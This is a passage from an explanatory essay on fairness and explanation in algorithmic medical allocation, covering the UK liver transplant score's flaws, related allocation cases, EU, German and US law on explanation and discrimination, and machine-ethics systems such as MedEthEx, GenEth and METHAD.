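The score's effect on the improvement is harder to determine because the scheme also replaced regional allocation with a national list. That change by itself would help very sick patients in regions with few livers. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the national list, or a better measure of need, accounts for the fall in deaths.

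The later figures are more mixed. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then the yearly figure has ranged from 6% to 12%, according to NHSBT's October 2025 monitoring report. The pandemic disrupted some of those years. Survival one year after transplant has not changed significantly.

As livers moved from younger to older patients, death rates on the waiting list evened out across the age range. Someone who thinks livers should go to whoever is most likely to die without one could call that a success, and would have no reason to count the decades of life a 30-year-old might gain.

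Deaths on the waiting list are a poor test of the cap. These statistics count a death at 31 the same as a death at 68, and neither they nor one-year survival measures years of life lost more than five years after a transplant. The scheme could do well on both measures and still produce fewer years of life than another ranking would have.

### The review, and the rules after it

NHSBT opened a formal review of the scheme and consulted patients in the spring of 2025. Seven patient groups responded jointly in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). Because they could not tell how much weight each factor carried, they wanted independent experts to review the calculation and wanted NHSBT to present it openly. They also asked NHSBT to reconsider the cap and take quality of life into account. One patient, who got a liver at 39 after waiting more than three years, described being too ill to work or do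 anything but nap on the sofa.

The committee presented draft recommendations in September 2025. *NLOS*, a response from the charity PSC Support, describes many of them. The charity is for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, which is one of the main reasons for liver transplants in Britain and which doctors typically diagnose in people in their twenties or thirties. The draft proposed a score based on need that would add quality of life and other clinical factors to UKELD. Age would no longer count as an unadjusted variable. Patients would get an appeals process, and they and their doctors would have a tool for calculating scores.

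In the *Medical Director Bulletin* for December 2025 and January 2026, Manas (2025) announced that the committee had finished and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead work to implement its review. Rowe was one of the doctors who criticised the Transplant Benefit Score in *The Lancet*. The allocation policy that took effect on 3 October 2025 still ranks patients by that score. Change may be slow, since PSC Support reports that, according to the review, adjustments agreed earlier had been left undone for more than five years.

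The proposal officially changes the scheme's goal from benefit to need. If the present score already measures mostly need, the bigger change will be in how the scheme measures it. The younger and older groups in Edinburgh had the same median UKELD, but the present score's forecasts of how soon they would die differed by almost 600 days. A ranking closer to UKELD would therefore help younger patients. If the forecast for the older patients was right, it would also lead to more deaths among them.

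### Why reading the formulas was not enough

Zarrinpar and Orinion discuss the score as an example of black-box decision-making, and its more than 20 weighted factors are too many for anyone to work out in their head. A statistician can still read the weight of every factor, because the formulas are ordinary regressions, but reading the weights would not have exposed either fault. The cancer anomaly appears only when someone puts the same patient through two separate formulas, each of which may look sensible alone. The cap is part of the definition of what the formulas predict, so it is not among the weights.

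People found the faults by calculating patients' scores and changing one fact at a time, such as age or a cancer diagnosis. The designers had run simulations before the scheme began, and Narayanan and colleagues think that in hindsight the results contained clear warnings. But the designers chose between rules by comparing total deaths and total years of life, and these totals can improve even when one group of patients does worse.

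Public explanations of the score also drew attention to the wrong part, the list of inputs. This emphasis encourages people to look for unfairness there. The list itself can mislead, because the 2025 policy still includes inpatient status without noting that in May 2023 NHSBT set its weight to zero in the formulas for patients without cancer.

Narayanan and colleagues argue that the target often matters more for fairness than the inputs do. They call the fault in the liver score a target-construct mismatch, because the algorithm predicts days gained within five years (the target) while people care about years of life gained (the construct). Such mismatches are common because the construct is usually hard to measure. Deleting age from the inputs would not remove the five-year cap. They would prefer better data, or a limit on how far recipients' ages may depart from a pattern that society accepts.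 Setting that limit would require someone to define the pattern, which is a moral choice, as is choosing the target.

### Costs, hearts and vaccines

A similar mismatch affected far more people in the United States. Hospitals there use commercial software to select patients with complex illnesses for care-management programmes, which offer extra help from nurses and easier access to appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product. It predicted the cost of each patient's care as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed.

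The software forecast patients' costs without using race as an input. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care, so an accurate forecast made them look healthier than they were. At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. When they worked with the manufacturer to predict a combination of health and cost instead, the disparity shrank by 84%.

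Rules that contain no forecast can also have effects that are hard to see from their wording. Until this month, British rules placed children behind adults whenever a heart came from a donor aged 16 or over. Anyone could read this order in the policy, but not how much longer it would make children wait. After doctors and families protested that children were waiting five times as long as adults, NHSBT announced on 2 December that it would give children much higher priority (The News International, *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash*, 2026).

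Stanford's medical centre had a similar problem in December 2020, when it used a points formula to decide which staff would get its first COVID-19 vaccines. Of the first 5,000 doses, only seven went to the centre's more than 1,300 resident doctors, many of whom were treating infected patients. Managers at first blamed "the algorithm", but Guo and Hao published its details in *MIT Technology Review* that month and showed that it was a short set of rules written by people. Staff got points for age and for how common infection was among people in their job and department. Most residents got few points for age because they were young, and they missed out on points for where they worked because they rotated between departments. No part of the formula measured contact with COVID-19 patients. Managers would probably have found the problem if they had scored one imaginary 30-year-old resident before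 the doses arrived.

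## What is a patient legally entitled to be told?

When Sarah Meredith asked how her liver score worked, staff told her she wouldn't understand it. A transplant service in the European Union that gave this answer today would risk breaking data protection law. Meredith could not have relied on the two most relevant rulings, which come from the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), because Britain has left the EU and British courts no longer have to follow the CJEU's new judgments.

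### When a score counts as a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any computer processing of personal data, whether or not it involves AI. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Articles 13 to 15 give anyone subject to such a decision a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences.

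The CJEU's *Case C-634/21* (2023) makes it harder to argue that organ allocation escapes these rules because a surgeon decides whether to accept each organ. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores consumers on how likely they are to repay a loan. After a lender turned a woman down, she asked SCHUFA for details. The company told her the score and outlined its methods, but kept the factors and their weights secret and said that its clients made the actual decisions. The CJEU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

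The CJEU wanted to close a gap that could have left the woman without an explanation. If the bank alone were treated as making a decision, SCHUFA would not owe her an explanation, and the bank could not give her one because it generally did not know how the score was calculated. Transplant patients can face the same problem. Meredith's doctors knew little about the liver score, and the service that ran it could have responded to a request for an explanation by saying that doctors choose whether to operate.

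The ruling's reach beyond credit is unsettled. The argument for applying it to organ allocation looks strong for a patient low on a list, because no doctor considers that patient when the computer offers the organ to someone else. The argument is weaker where doctors choose among several candidates and treat the score as one consideration. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* points out that a score's effect depends mainly on how much weight its users give it. A score from the same formula could therefore count as a "decision" in one hospital but not in another.

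If an organ score does count as a decision, the service that runs it needs legal grounds for using the score as well as an explanation of it. The CJEU reads Article 22 as a ban that applies even if nobody complains, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that legislation authorises. A further restriction applies because every allocation score uses health data, which automated decisions may use only with explicit consent or for a substantial public interest with a basis in law. Patients who must agree to the score to join the list are hardly free to refuse, so legislation seems a sounder basis than consent.

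### What the explanation must contain

The second ruling, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), arose after a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The credit agency told her that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested that she was creditworthy, although the phone company had refused her because it considered her uncreditworthy.

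An expert appointed by the Viennese court thought the woman needed the data used, the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the calculation. The CJEU disagreed, holding that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy the law, because neither is concise and intelligible. The agency had to explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" in a way that let her understand which of her data it had used, even if the calculation was complex.

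By this standard, a transplant service could publish every coefficient, as the American network does, and still fail to give a patient an adequate explanation. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how much the result would have changed if the data had been different. In the example of the three liver patients, the hospital did this when it told B which forecast would have put B first.

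The words "actually applied" rule out a neat explanation that does not match the calculation. The agency had to explain why the real credit profile differed from the "equal weighting" version. This requirement raises doubt about explaining black-box models with post hoc methods such as LIME and SHAP, because they estimate how much each input mattered.

Explaining a ranking can reveal another patient's data, a problem that is less pressing with credit. B came second because of C's forecasts, which are C's medical data. Where an explanation would reveal other people's data or trade secrets, the CJEU requires the organisation to give the disputed material to a regulator or court, which decides case by case how much the person may see. National law cannot, as Austria's did, exclude access as a rule whenever a trade secret is at stake. B might therefore learn how large a gain would have put B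 first, while a regulator checks C's figures in private.

### Which systems are high-risk

The main duties in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device that needs an outside safety assessment, or because its use is listed in Annex III. The annex includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential services, including healthcare, and systems for emergency patient triage.

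The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat emergency department software as high-risk under Annex III if it prioritises patients without diagnosing or clinically assessing them. Triage software that qualifies as a medical device and meets the Act's conditions for products is high-risk under those conditions instead.

None of the examples for either Annex III entry involves organs. The closest is a system that ranks people for a limited supply of home-care hours, which the European Commission considers high-risk because it materially influences access to care. The same reasoning should cover a national organ list if it is run by a public authority or on behalf of one. The draft excludes software that estimates healing times for hospital bed management from the triage entry, although in a full intensive care unit such estimates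 could affect who gets the next bed.

A system's risk classification depends on what the system is for, so adding a doctor's signature does not make it low-risk. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, no longer applies once a person really makes the decision. A tool that only shows rescuers casualties' locations and temperatures is exempt from high-risk status because it doesn't rank anyone.

### Is a points rule "AI"?

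All of this applies only to an "AI system", which must be a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" (Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, so Stanford's vaccine formula and the old American lung classes would be outside the Act.

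Fitted regressions are harder to classify. A computer estimated the weights in the American and British liver scores from patient records, which is inference in the ordinary statistical sense. But the Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition of an AI system, which do not bind the courts, exclude long-established methods such as linear and logistic regression, on the ground that these methods do not go beyond basic data processing.

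| How the ranking is produced | Right to an explanation under the GDPR, if the ranking decides | AI system under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff fill in a chart by hand | No | No |
| Computer applies a hand-written points rule | Yes | No |
| Computer applies a fitted regression | Yes | Disputed, though the Commission's guidelines suggest not |
| Neural network | Yes | Yes |

For allocation, basing the high-risk duties on what a score decides would make more sense than basing them on the technique behind it. Both faults in the British liver score arose in calculators that a statistician can read line by line. The argument for exempting regressions is practical, since medicine uses many small risk formulas and the full set of duties would be a heavy burden for such simple calculators.

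### Notice, explanation and dates

Under Article 26(11) of the AI Act, a hospital that uses an Annex III system to make or assist decisions about people must tell them so. If such a decision significantly affects a person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 86 entitles them, on request, to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

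Unlike the GDPR right, the Article 86 right applies even when a doctor makes the final choice. But it applies only where other EU law does not already provide an explanation, and only to systems listed in Annex III. Oddly, this may cover simpler software that just sorts the triage queue but not software that diagnoses patients, because diagnostic software counts as a medical device and could be classed as high-risk only through the product route. A patient could reply that Annex III lists emergency triage whatever route a system takes.

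No patient can use these rights yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force six days earlier and postponed them, partly because the standards bodies had missed their deadlines for the technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027 and those for regulated products from 2 August 2028. Systems already in use get more time, but datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* gives 2 August 2030 as the final deadline for those intended for public authorities.

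### Equal treatment as a human right

Human rights law applies to every kind of allocation rule, including a paper chart, but it gives nobody a right to an organ. Lebret cites *Pentiacova v. Moldova*, in which kidney patients complained that the state underfunded dialysis. The European Court of Human Rights declared the claim inadmissible and said that states have more latitude when they set priorities for scarce resources. According to Lebret, states do owe patients access without unjustified discrimination, through a fair process with objective reasons for the allocation.

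Discrimination can be direct, when a rule treats people differently because of a protected characteristic, or indirect, when a neutral rule harms one group in practice. Neither has to be deliberate, so NHSBT could not defend itself by showing that nobody there meant to disadvantage younger patients. A court would ask whether younger and older patients were in comparable situations, and then whether the difference in treatment served a legitimate aim by proportionate means.

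European judges examine age less strictly than race or sex. The race term in the old American kidney equation would therefore be much harder to defend before the European Court of Human Rights than a liver score that favours older people. Extra points for a disadvantaged group can be lawful as positive action, but Lebret notes that the EU's judges reject automatic and unconditional priority. A small correction, like the 1.33 points added to women's liver scores, is more compatible with this position than a rule that always put women first.

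Lebret warns in the same article that discrimination law works poorly when a disadvantage comes from a combination of characteristics, and machine-learning models often sort people by such combinations. A fair ranking also cannot help patients who never reach the waiting list. Women and girls get onto transplant waiting lists less often than men, and medical factors alone do not explain the difference. Lebret therefore wants states to address these earlier barriers as well as check the algorithm.

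### Germany's triage law

Germany's highest court has considered the duty to prevent discrimination. During the pandemic, people with disabilities complained that nothing in German law protected them if intensive care beds ran out. Doctors' associations had published a triage guideline, but it was not binding, and it included other illnesses and frailty among the factors for doctors to consider. The complainants feared that doctors would treat disability as a sign of poor prospects.

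In December 2021 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that parliament had failed in its duty to protect disabled people in triage, and ordered it to act without delay. The judges accepted that doctors may choose patients by their chance of surviving the current illness. They were concerned that doctors might end up judging patients by long-term life expectancy or quality of life instead. The court let parliament choose the remedy, which could include substantive criteria or requirements for a second doctor's opinion, documentation or training.

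Parliament responded in 2022 with section 5c of the Infection Protection Act. Doctors could consider only a patient's current and short-term chance of survival. They could not count age, disability, frailty or quality of life against anyone, or take a bed from one patient to give it to another with better prospects. Two experienced specialists had to agree on each decision, and doctors had to document it. The law did not give a patient who was not chosen a right to a personal explanation.

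Emergency and intensive care doctors then challenged the law, and in a decision published in November 2025 the same court struck down its triage rules. The judges found that the rules restricted doctors' professional freedom and that the federal parliament had no power to make them. Parliament's power over infectious disease covers containing an epidemic, but not distributing treatment among those who fall ill. The constitutional ban on disability discrimination still stands, but the sixteen states are now responsible for writing triage rules that satisfy it.

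### Rules in the United States

American federal law gives patients no general right to an explanation of a score. Since May 2025, a 2024 rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in federally funded healthcare, has required hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their patient care decision tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. Hospitals do not have to tell patients what they find. The rule also covers tools that are not automated, such as paper triage charts. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity but left the section on decision tools in place.

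A second 2024 rule required makers of certified health-record software to give users information about the predictive tools they supplied, including how developers trained the tools and tested them for fairness. This information went to hospitals and doctors, not patients. In December 2025 the health department proposed removing these "model card" requirements as part of wider deregulation.

The Food and Drug Administration also regulates some clinical software as medical devices. Congress exempted certain tools that let a health professional independently review the basis of a recommendation, which gives developers a reason to disclose that basis to doctors. The agency relaxed its interpretation of the exemption in January 2026. Transplant patients depend more on the organ network's own rules, which require hospitals to tell patients in writing when they are added to or removed from the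 waiting list.

### What a low-ranked patient can contest

Suppose that B, who was passed over for the liver that went to C, lives in an EU country where legislation allows a computer's ranking to determine who gets a liver. B can see the data behind the forecasts and have an incorrect blood test result corrected. The service must explain that it ranks patients by years gained, and how B's own data led to the result. B can also challenge the ranking and ask for a person to review it, because the CJEU treats both rights as minimum safeguards even where a law authorises the automated decision.

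The reviewer can check whether B's forecast without a transplant should have been four years rather than six. But a reviewer who has to apply the benefit rule cannot replace it with the utility rule, which would favour B. B would have to take any objection to the rule itself to the people who made it, or to a court.

A discrimination claim comes closest to requiring the state to give a moral reason, because the state must name a legitimate aim and show that its means are proportionate. A young patient could bring one to make the state defend the five-year cap. The state might answer that its data stopped at five years and that the rule reduced deaths on the waiting list. States have wide latitude in allocating scarce resources, so a court could accept this answer without deciding whether another rule would be fairer. Some philosophers argue that patients have a moral right to a justification,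 but none of these laws requires a hospital to persuade B that C should have had the liver.

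## What do machine-ethics proposals demand of a medical system?

In 2006 the philosopher James Moor classified machines by the role ethics plays in how they work. An implicit ethical agent behaves acceptably because its designers built safe behaviour into it. An explicit ethical agent represents ethical principles, uses them to compare its possible actions, and performs the best one. A full ethical agent is also conscious and has free will, which so far seems to mean only people. By these definitions, the liver and lung scores are implicit agents at most.

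The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson think that medical machines should be explicit agents. In a chapter of van Rysewyk and Pontier's *Machine Medical Ethics* (2015), they argue that designers cannot foresee every situation, so a machine with general principles will handle unexpected ones better than a machine with a list of safe behaviours. It can also show its users the principle behind a choice, and people can correct a principle that proves wrong. The Andersons hold the designers, not the machine, morally responsible for what it does, and therefore think designers should work with ethicists.

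This requires more of a system than the law does. If B asked why it was right for C to get the liver, such a system would have to give a moral principle as well as the arithmetic. The principle might still be a bad one, and much of the dispute about these systems is about where their principles come from.

### From adding up pleasure to weighing duties

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes the Andersons' first program, JEREMY, which followed Jeremy Bentham's version of utilitarianism. For each person an action would affect, the user estimated the pleasure or displeasure on a scale from 2 to −2 and chose a likelihood of 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. The program multiplied the two numbers for each person, added the results, and recommended the action with the highest total. An action that was very likely to please one person greatly and had a small chance of greatly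 displeasing another scored 2 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.2 = 1.2.

The Andersons and Armen gave up judging actions by their total good because an action with a good total can still wrong one person, and the approach could even favour killing one person to save five. They turned instead to W. D. Ross's theory that people have several prima facie duties, each of which holds unless a weightier one overrides it in a particular case. Ross relied on intuition to decide which duty is weightier, which doesn't help a programmer and lets people rationalise whatever they already want to do. The Andersons and Armen therefore built MedEthEx to weigh the duties in one medical dilemma, using three of the four principles of principlism: autonomy, beneficence and non-maleficence.

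### One dilemma, 18 cases

In the dilemma, a competent adult refuses a treatment a doctor recommended. The doctor can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind, but cannot force the treatment on the patient.

Each action gets a score for each duty. If the refusal will probably lead to severe harm that the treatment would prevent, accepting it scores −2 on non-maleficence and trying again scores +2. For some harm the scores are −1 and +1, and for no harm both are 0. Beneficence is scored the same way, using the lost improvement in quality of life instead of harm. Trying again always scores −1 on autonomy. Accepting scores +2 if the patient's decision is fully autonomous and +1 if it is not, for example because the patient has misunderstood the facts or is acting from an irrational fear. Three levels of harm, three of lost benefit and two of autonomy give 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible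 cases.

The researchers gave the computer the right answer to four of them. They took these answers from a book by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from their team's ethicist.

| What the patient refuses, and why | Harm | Benefit lost | Fully autonomous? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, because of long-standing religious beliefs | Severe | Large | Yes | Accept |
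| A drug that would only ease the symptoms of a passing virus, because of a false rumour | None | Some | No | Accept |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months of life, because the patient denies having cancer | Some | Some | No | Try again |
| Safe surgery to remove a large facial growth, because of depression | None | Large | No | Try again |

The researchers then used inductive logic programming to search for a rule that fit these answers. They created the incorrect choices by swapping the two actions in each case. The program starts with the hypothesis that every action is better than every other, then adds and tightens if-then conditions until the rule is true of all four correct choices and false of all four incorrect ones. It keeps the conditions as loose as it can, so the rule also covers cases outside the training set.

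The rule compares two actions by subtracting the second action's scores from the first's. Call the differences N for non-maleficence, B for beneficence and A for autonomy. The first action is better if at least one of these lines is true:

1. A is at least 3.
2. N is at least −1, B is at least −3 and A is at least −1.
3. N is at least 1 and A is at least −2.
4. B is at least 3 and A is at least −2.

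The rule is that a health worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would cause any harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit. The health worker should therefore accept the refusal in 11 of the 18 cases, including all nine in which the decision is fully autonomous, and challenge it in the other seven.

Anderson and Anderson, in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* (2009), score a case that was not among the four. A patient who fully understands the consequences refuses an antibiotic on religious grounds, but this time the likely complications are mild. Accepting the refusal scores −1 on non-maleficence, −1 on beneficence and +2 on autonomy, while trying again scores +1, +1 and −1. Subtracting the scores for trying again from those for accepting gives N = −2, B = −2 and A = 3, so line 1 is true and accepting is better. With the actions swapped, A is −3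 and every line is false.

Now suppose the same patient refuses because of a false rumour that the antibiotic is dangerous. Accepting the refusal scores only +1 on autonomy, so subtracting its scores from those for trying again gives N = 2, B = 2 and A = −2. Line 3 is true, so the doctor should try again. An adviser built on this rule can therefore show the doctor which fact decided the case and which principle makes that fact matter.

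Anderson and colleagues chose this kind of rule because they thought simple weights could not express how the duties relate, and arithmetic supports them. Under the rule, the doctor should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous even if only slight harm is at stake. In that case N is 2 and A is −2, so if each duty had a fixed weight, harm would have to weigh more than autonomy. But when a fully autonomous patient faces severe harm, N is 4 and A is −3, and with the same weights the doctor would have to challenge that patient too. A points system could avoid this only by scoring full autonomy much higher than +2. Line 1 of the learned rule makes explicit that no amount of harm outweighs a fully autonomous refusal.

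The rule gave the accepted answer in all 14 remaining cases. This is a modest result, because an ethicist could have filled in all 18 answers by hand, and the test answers came from the same sources as the training answers. The computer contributed a short statement of the principle behind the answers, which the Andersons believe nobody had put into words before.

*MedEthEx* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) presents the system as an adviser for health workers. The Andersons later used the same rule in a small robot that reminds patients to take their medication. If a patient refuses, the robot must decide whether to notify a supervisor. The Andersons treated notifying the supervisor as equivalent to trying again.

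### GenEth and its test

The designers of MedEthEx chose its duties and its scale in advance. Anderson and Anderson (2014) then developed GenEth, a program that works out both in a dialogue with an ethicist. The ethicist describes a dilemma, picks the right action, and names a feature that one action has and the other lacks, such as harm to somebody. The program infers from this a duty to minimise or maximise the feature. It then prompts the ethicist for a dilemma in which the answer would be the opposite.

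If two cases have identical scores and the ethicist gives them opposite answers, the program flags a contradiction. The ethicist must then change one answer, name a feature that the description left out, or adopt a finer scale. A transplant committee could use this procedure without letting a machine decide anything. Members who ranked two apparently identical pairs of patients differently would have to say what the difference was.

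The Andersons checked the resulting principles with an "Ethical Turing Test", which *GenEth* (2018) defines as a comparison between the judgements the principles produce and those of ethicists. The ethicists agreed with the system on 123 of 140 questions, or about 88%. This is good evidence that the program can capture how ethicists think, but the test could not reveal a mistake that the ethicists share.

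### METHAD

*Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022) describes METHAD, a system that advises whether to give or continue a treatment and is meant to cover a wide range of clinical dilemmas. It turns principlism into 20 questions. For beneficence and non-maleficence, the user enters how much the treatment might lengthen or shorten life, how it might change the quality of life, and how likely each effect is. Patients can use a slider to show whether they would prefer a longer life or a better one. The questions about autonomy cover the patient's capacity to decide, any written instructions, and how well a relative knows the patient's wishes.

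The answers feed into a fuzzy cognitive map, a network of factors that raise or lower one another. METHAD's map has 21 nodes and 54 weighted connections. Some nodes stand for facts about the patient and others for the principles. At each step, every node multiplies each incoming value by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, and uses an S-shaped curve to turn the total into a number between 0 and 1.

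Suppose the autonomy node gives capacity a weight of 0.9 and adulthood a weight of 0.4 (both invented). A competent adult's total is 1.3, which a standard curve converts to 0.79. An adult without capacity has a total of 0.4, which becomes 0.60. The autonomy node passes its value to other nodes, and the process repeats until the values stop changing. The last node's value is the recommendation, from 0 (strongly against treatment) to 1 (strongly in favour).

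A genetic algorithm set the weights. It starts with random sets of weights, keeps those whose recommendations come closest to the ethicists' answers, combines them with occasional random changes, and repeats. The team took 69 cases from published casebooks, looking for the kind that hospital ethics committees decide. Where a book suggested no answer, the team's ethicists supplied the one they thought a committee would most likely give.

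METHAD agreed with the ethicists on 92% of the cases used in training and 75% of the cases held back for testing. Random guessing would agree 50% of the time. In the test cases, agreement was highest, at 92%, for patients refusing treatment. It was 60% for futile treatment and 27% for mental health, a category with only three cases.

METHAD had particular trouble with competent patients who refuse a highly beneficial treatment, such as Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse blood. Its scores for treating them against their will were 0.3 to 0.6 too high. Most of its training cases had linked large benefits and low risks with treatment, and it had not learned that a competent refusal can outweigh both. The team reduced the error by adding variations in which autonomy was decisive. MedEthEx avoids the problem because line 1 of its rule settles such cases outright.

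The two systems also differ in how their recommendations can be explained. Meier and colleagues rejected deep neural networks as too opaque and true-or-false methods such as decision trees as too rigid for clinical cases. In METHAD's map, an ethicist can see what each node stands for, inspect each weight, and follow a recommendation as it forms. In one example, the score first jumps towards treatment because the benefits are enormous, then falls as the patient's competent refusal takes effect. But the result is a number such as 0.45, and the map's 54 weights do not give a doctor a principle to repeat to the patient. METHAD therefore meets the Andersons' demand for a stated reason less well than MedEthEx, a much cruder system.

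The *METHAD* project page, by Meier, Hein and colleagues, lists 26 published commentaries on the article, including one by Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer. The team replied to some of them in a further paper, which also discusses whether applying machine intelligence to ethical decisions is desirable at all. The original article had already ruled out unsupervised use for the foreseeable future, and suggested that METHAD might help to train students or give families informal guidance. It also raised the possibility that such systems could one day help in emergencies that require more moral decisions than people have time to make.

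### Building the argument into the decision

*Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (Baum, Hermanns and Speith, 2019) argues that behaving well is not enough to make a machine trustworthy. A machine usually lacks some of the facts, so even a well-designed one will sometimes do the wrong thing, and people need to know its reasons. The paper proposes that the machine reach its decisions by constructing arguments, which can then serve as its explanation.

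Their example is closer to allocation than the refusal dilemma is, because several patients compete for one resource. A care robot serves three hospital rooms. Patients can call it, but a call doesn't show whether they want water or need resuscitation. (If patients could state a priority, they would be tempted to claim the highest one.) The robot must use only the probability of each task to choose between answering the call and recharging its battery.

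A robot that simply maximised expected benefit might not resuscitate a patient who needs it now, to save power for several patients who may need it later. Some ethicists would consider this wrong, and Baum and colleagues add that people who saw it happen would stop trusting the robot. They therefore give the robot ranked principles, including that it must answer an urgent call and that it must recharge if a call is minor and answering would leave too little power to return to the charger.

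For every situation the robot might be in, it constructs an argument from each principle that applies. For example, if the situation might be an emergency, the principle that emergencies must be answered gives the robot an argument for answering. The strength of an argument is the probability of the situation multiplied by the importance of the principle. For each action, the robot adds the expected benefit to the combined strength of the arguments for it, then chooses the action with the highest total.

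Suppose the battery is low and there is a 5% chance that a call is urgent. If the principle about urgent calls has an importance of 10 and the principle about recharging has an importance of 1, answering gets 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 and recharging gets 0.95 × 1 = 0.95. If the expected benefits are equal, the robot recharges. If the importance of urgent calls were 20 instead, answering would get 1.0 and the robot would go to the patient. (The figures are invented.)

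The stored arguments are the ones that produced the decision, so an explanation drawn from them would give the actual reasons rather than a guess made afterwards. The robot could truthfully tell a neglected patient that an emergency had seemed unlikely and that its battery was low. But it could not use the stored arguments to explain why urgent calls had an importance of 10 rather than 20.

Baum and colleagues say that the system might not be verifiably ethical but that its behaviour would always be justifiable, meaning that it acts on the strongest reasons it has been given. A robot with badly chosen weights would also meet this standard, so it is weaker than justifiability in the sense used so far. They leave to later research how to weigh reasons and how to turn the stored arguments into explanations that suit a listener. Because the robot adds up the strengths of its reasons, nobody can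 guarantee that it will always attempt a rescue. For very dangerous uses, they would let principles override every other consideration.

### Whose judgements does the machine learn?

Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (2018), object that the Andersons' systems rest on the intuitions of ethicists. Experiments have found that irrelevant details of a situation sway people's moral intuitions, and Hooker and Kim doubt that professionals are much better. Their evidence about professionals is indirect because, as they acknowledge, the review they cite mainly compares ethicists' beliefs with their behaviour. But the objection does not depend on ethicists being unusually bad judges, because MedEthEx learned from the judgements of one book and one team member, and any mistake in them would have gone into its rule.

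Hooker and Kim think the medication robot contains such a mistake. The Andersons scored notifying a supervisor as a violation of the patient's autonomy. Hooker and Kim reply that a report does not stop patients from doing anything they plan to do, unless it leads to them losing privileges without their consent.

Their criticism of how MedEthEx scores autonomy matters more for allocation. Suppose a company could benefit 10,000 shareholders by giving false evidence that sends an innocent manager to prison. If each shareholder's benefit counts as 1, the violation of the manager's autonomy would need a score of −10,001 to rule this out. With one shareholder, −2 would be enough. The manager is wronged equally in both cases, so the score should not depend on how many people profit.

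Hooker and Kim would derive rules from consistency instead. An agent acts for reasons and must be able to believe rationally that those reasons would still hold if everyone who had them acted the same way. Lying for convenience fails this test, because if everyone did it, nobody would believe the lies. An action must also not interfere with other people's ethical plans without their consent. Among the actions that meet both conditions, the agent must choose one that produces at least as much utility as any other. A machine could then explain an action by citing its reasons, and its programmers would need human judgement only for matters of fact.

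That last claim looks too optimistic for the three liver patients. A hospital could, without contradiction, want every hospital to prioritize the sickest patient, or want every hospital to prioritize the patient who would gain the most years of life. The utility test would have to decide between these policies, and someone would first have to define utility, whether as years gained or something else.

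In another chapter of van Rysewyk and Pontier's collection, Joshua Lucas and Gary Comstock defend a form of utilitarianism that reaches the same verdict as the prima facie duties in the medical case the Andersons investigated. The machine's agreement with ethicists on such a case therefore cannot show that it has the right principle, and the two theories may still disagree about untested cases.

The Andersons have three replies to the worry that ethicists disagree with one another. First, ethicists agree about a great deal, including the wrongness of slavery, and most believe moral questions can have correct answers. Second, breaking a dispute down into features and intensities may resolve it, or at least show exactly what it is about. Third, machines probably should not act where no consensus exists. Tatjana Kochetkova, writing in van Rysewyk and Pontier's collection, would similarly limit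 medical machines to cases that professional codes already cover.

Keeping machines out of disputed cases is sensible for a household robot, but it would exclude them from organ allocation, where the basic principles are disputed. Hooker and Kim point out that a machine may face situations where doing nothing is also a choice. If a hospital waits for ethicists to agree about A, B and C, the liver will be wasted.

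### What allocation would require

MedEthEx and METHAD each consider one patient at a time. Applying the MedEthEx rule to the three liver patients shows what this leaves out. All three want the transplant, so autonomy does not separate them. Each will die early without it, which counts as severe harm, and each stands to benefit greatly. Whoever gets the liver, one patient is saved from severe harm and two are not, so N, B and A are all 0 for any pair of patients. Line 2 of the rule is then true in both directions, so under the rule giving the liver to patient A is better than giving it to patient B, and vice versa.

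Anderson and colleagues trained the rule for a dilemma in which the two actions never tie on autonomy, and they intended to find out whether it would work in other dilemmas. But the rule could not rank a waiting list without new training and a different way of describing the cases.

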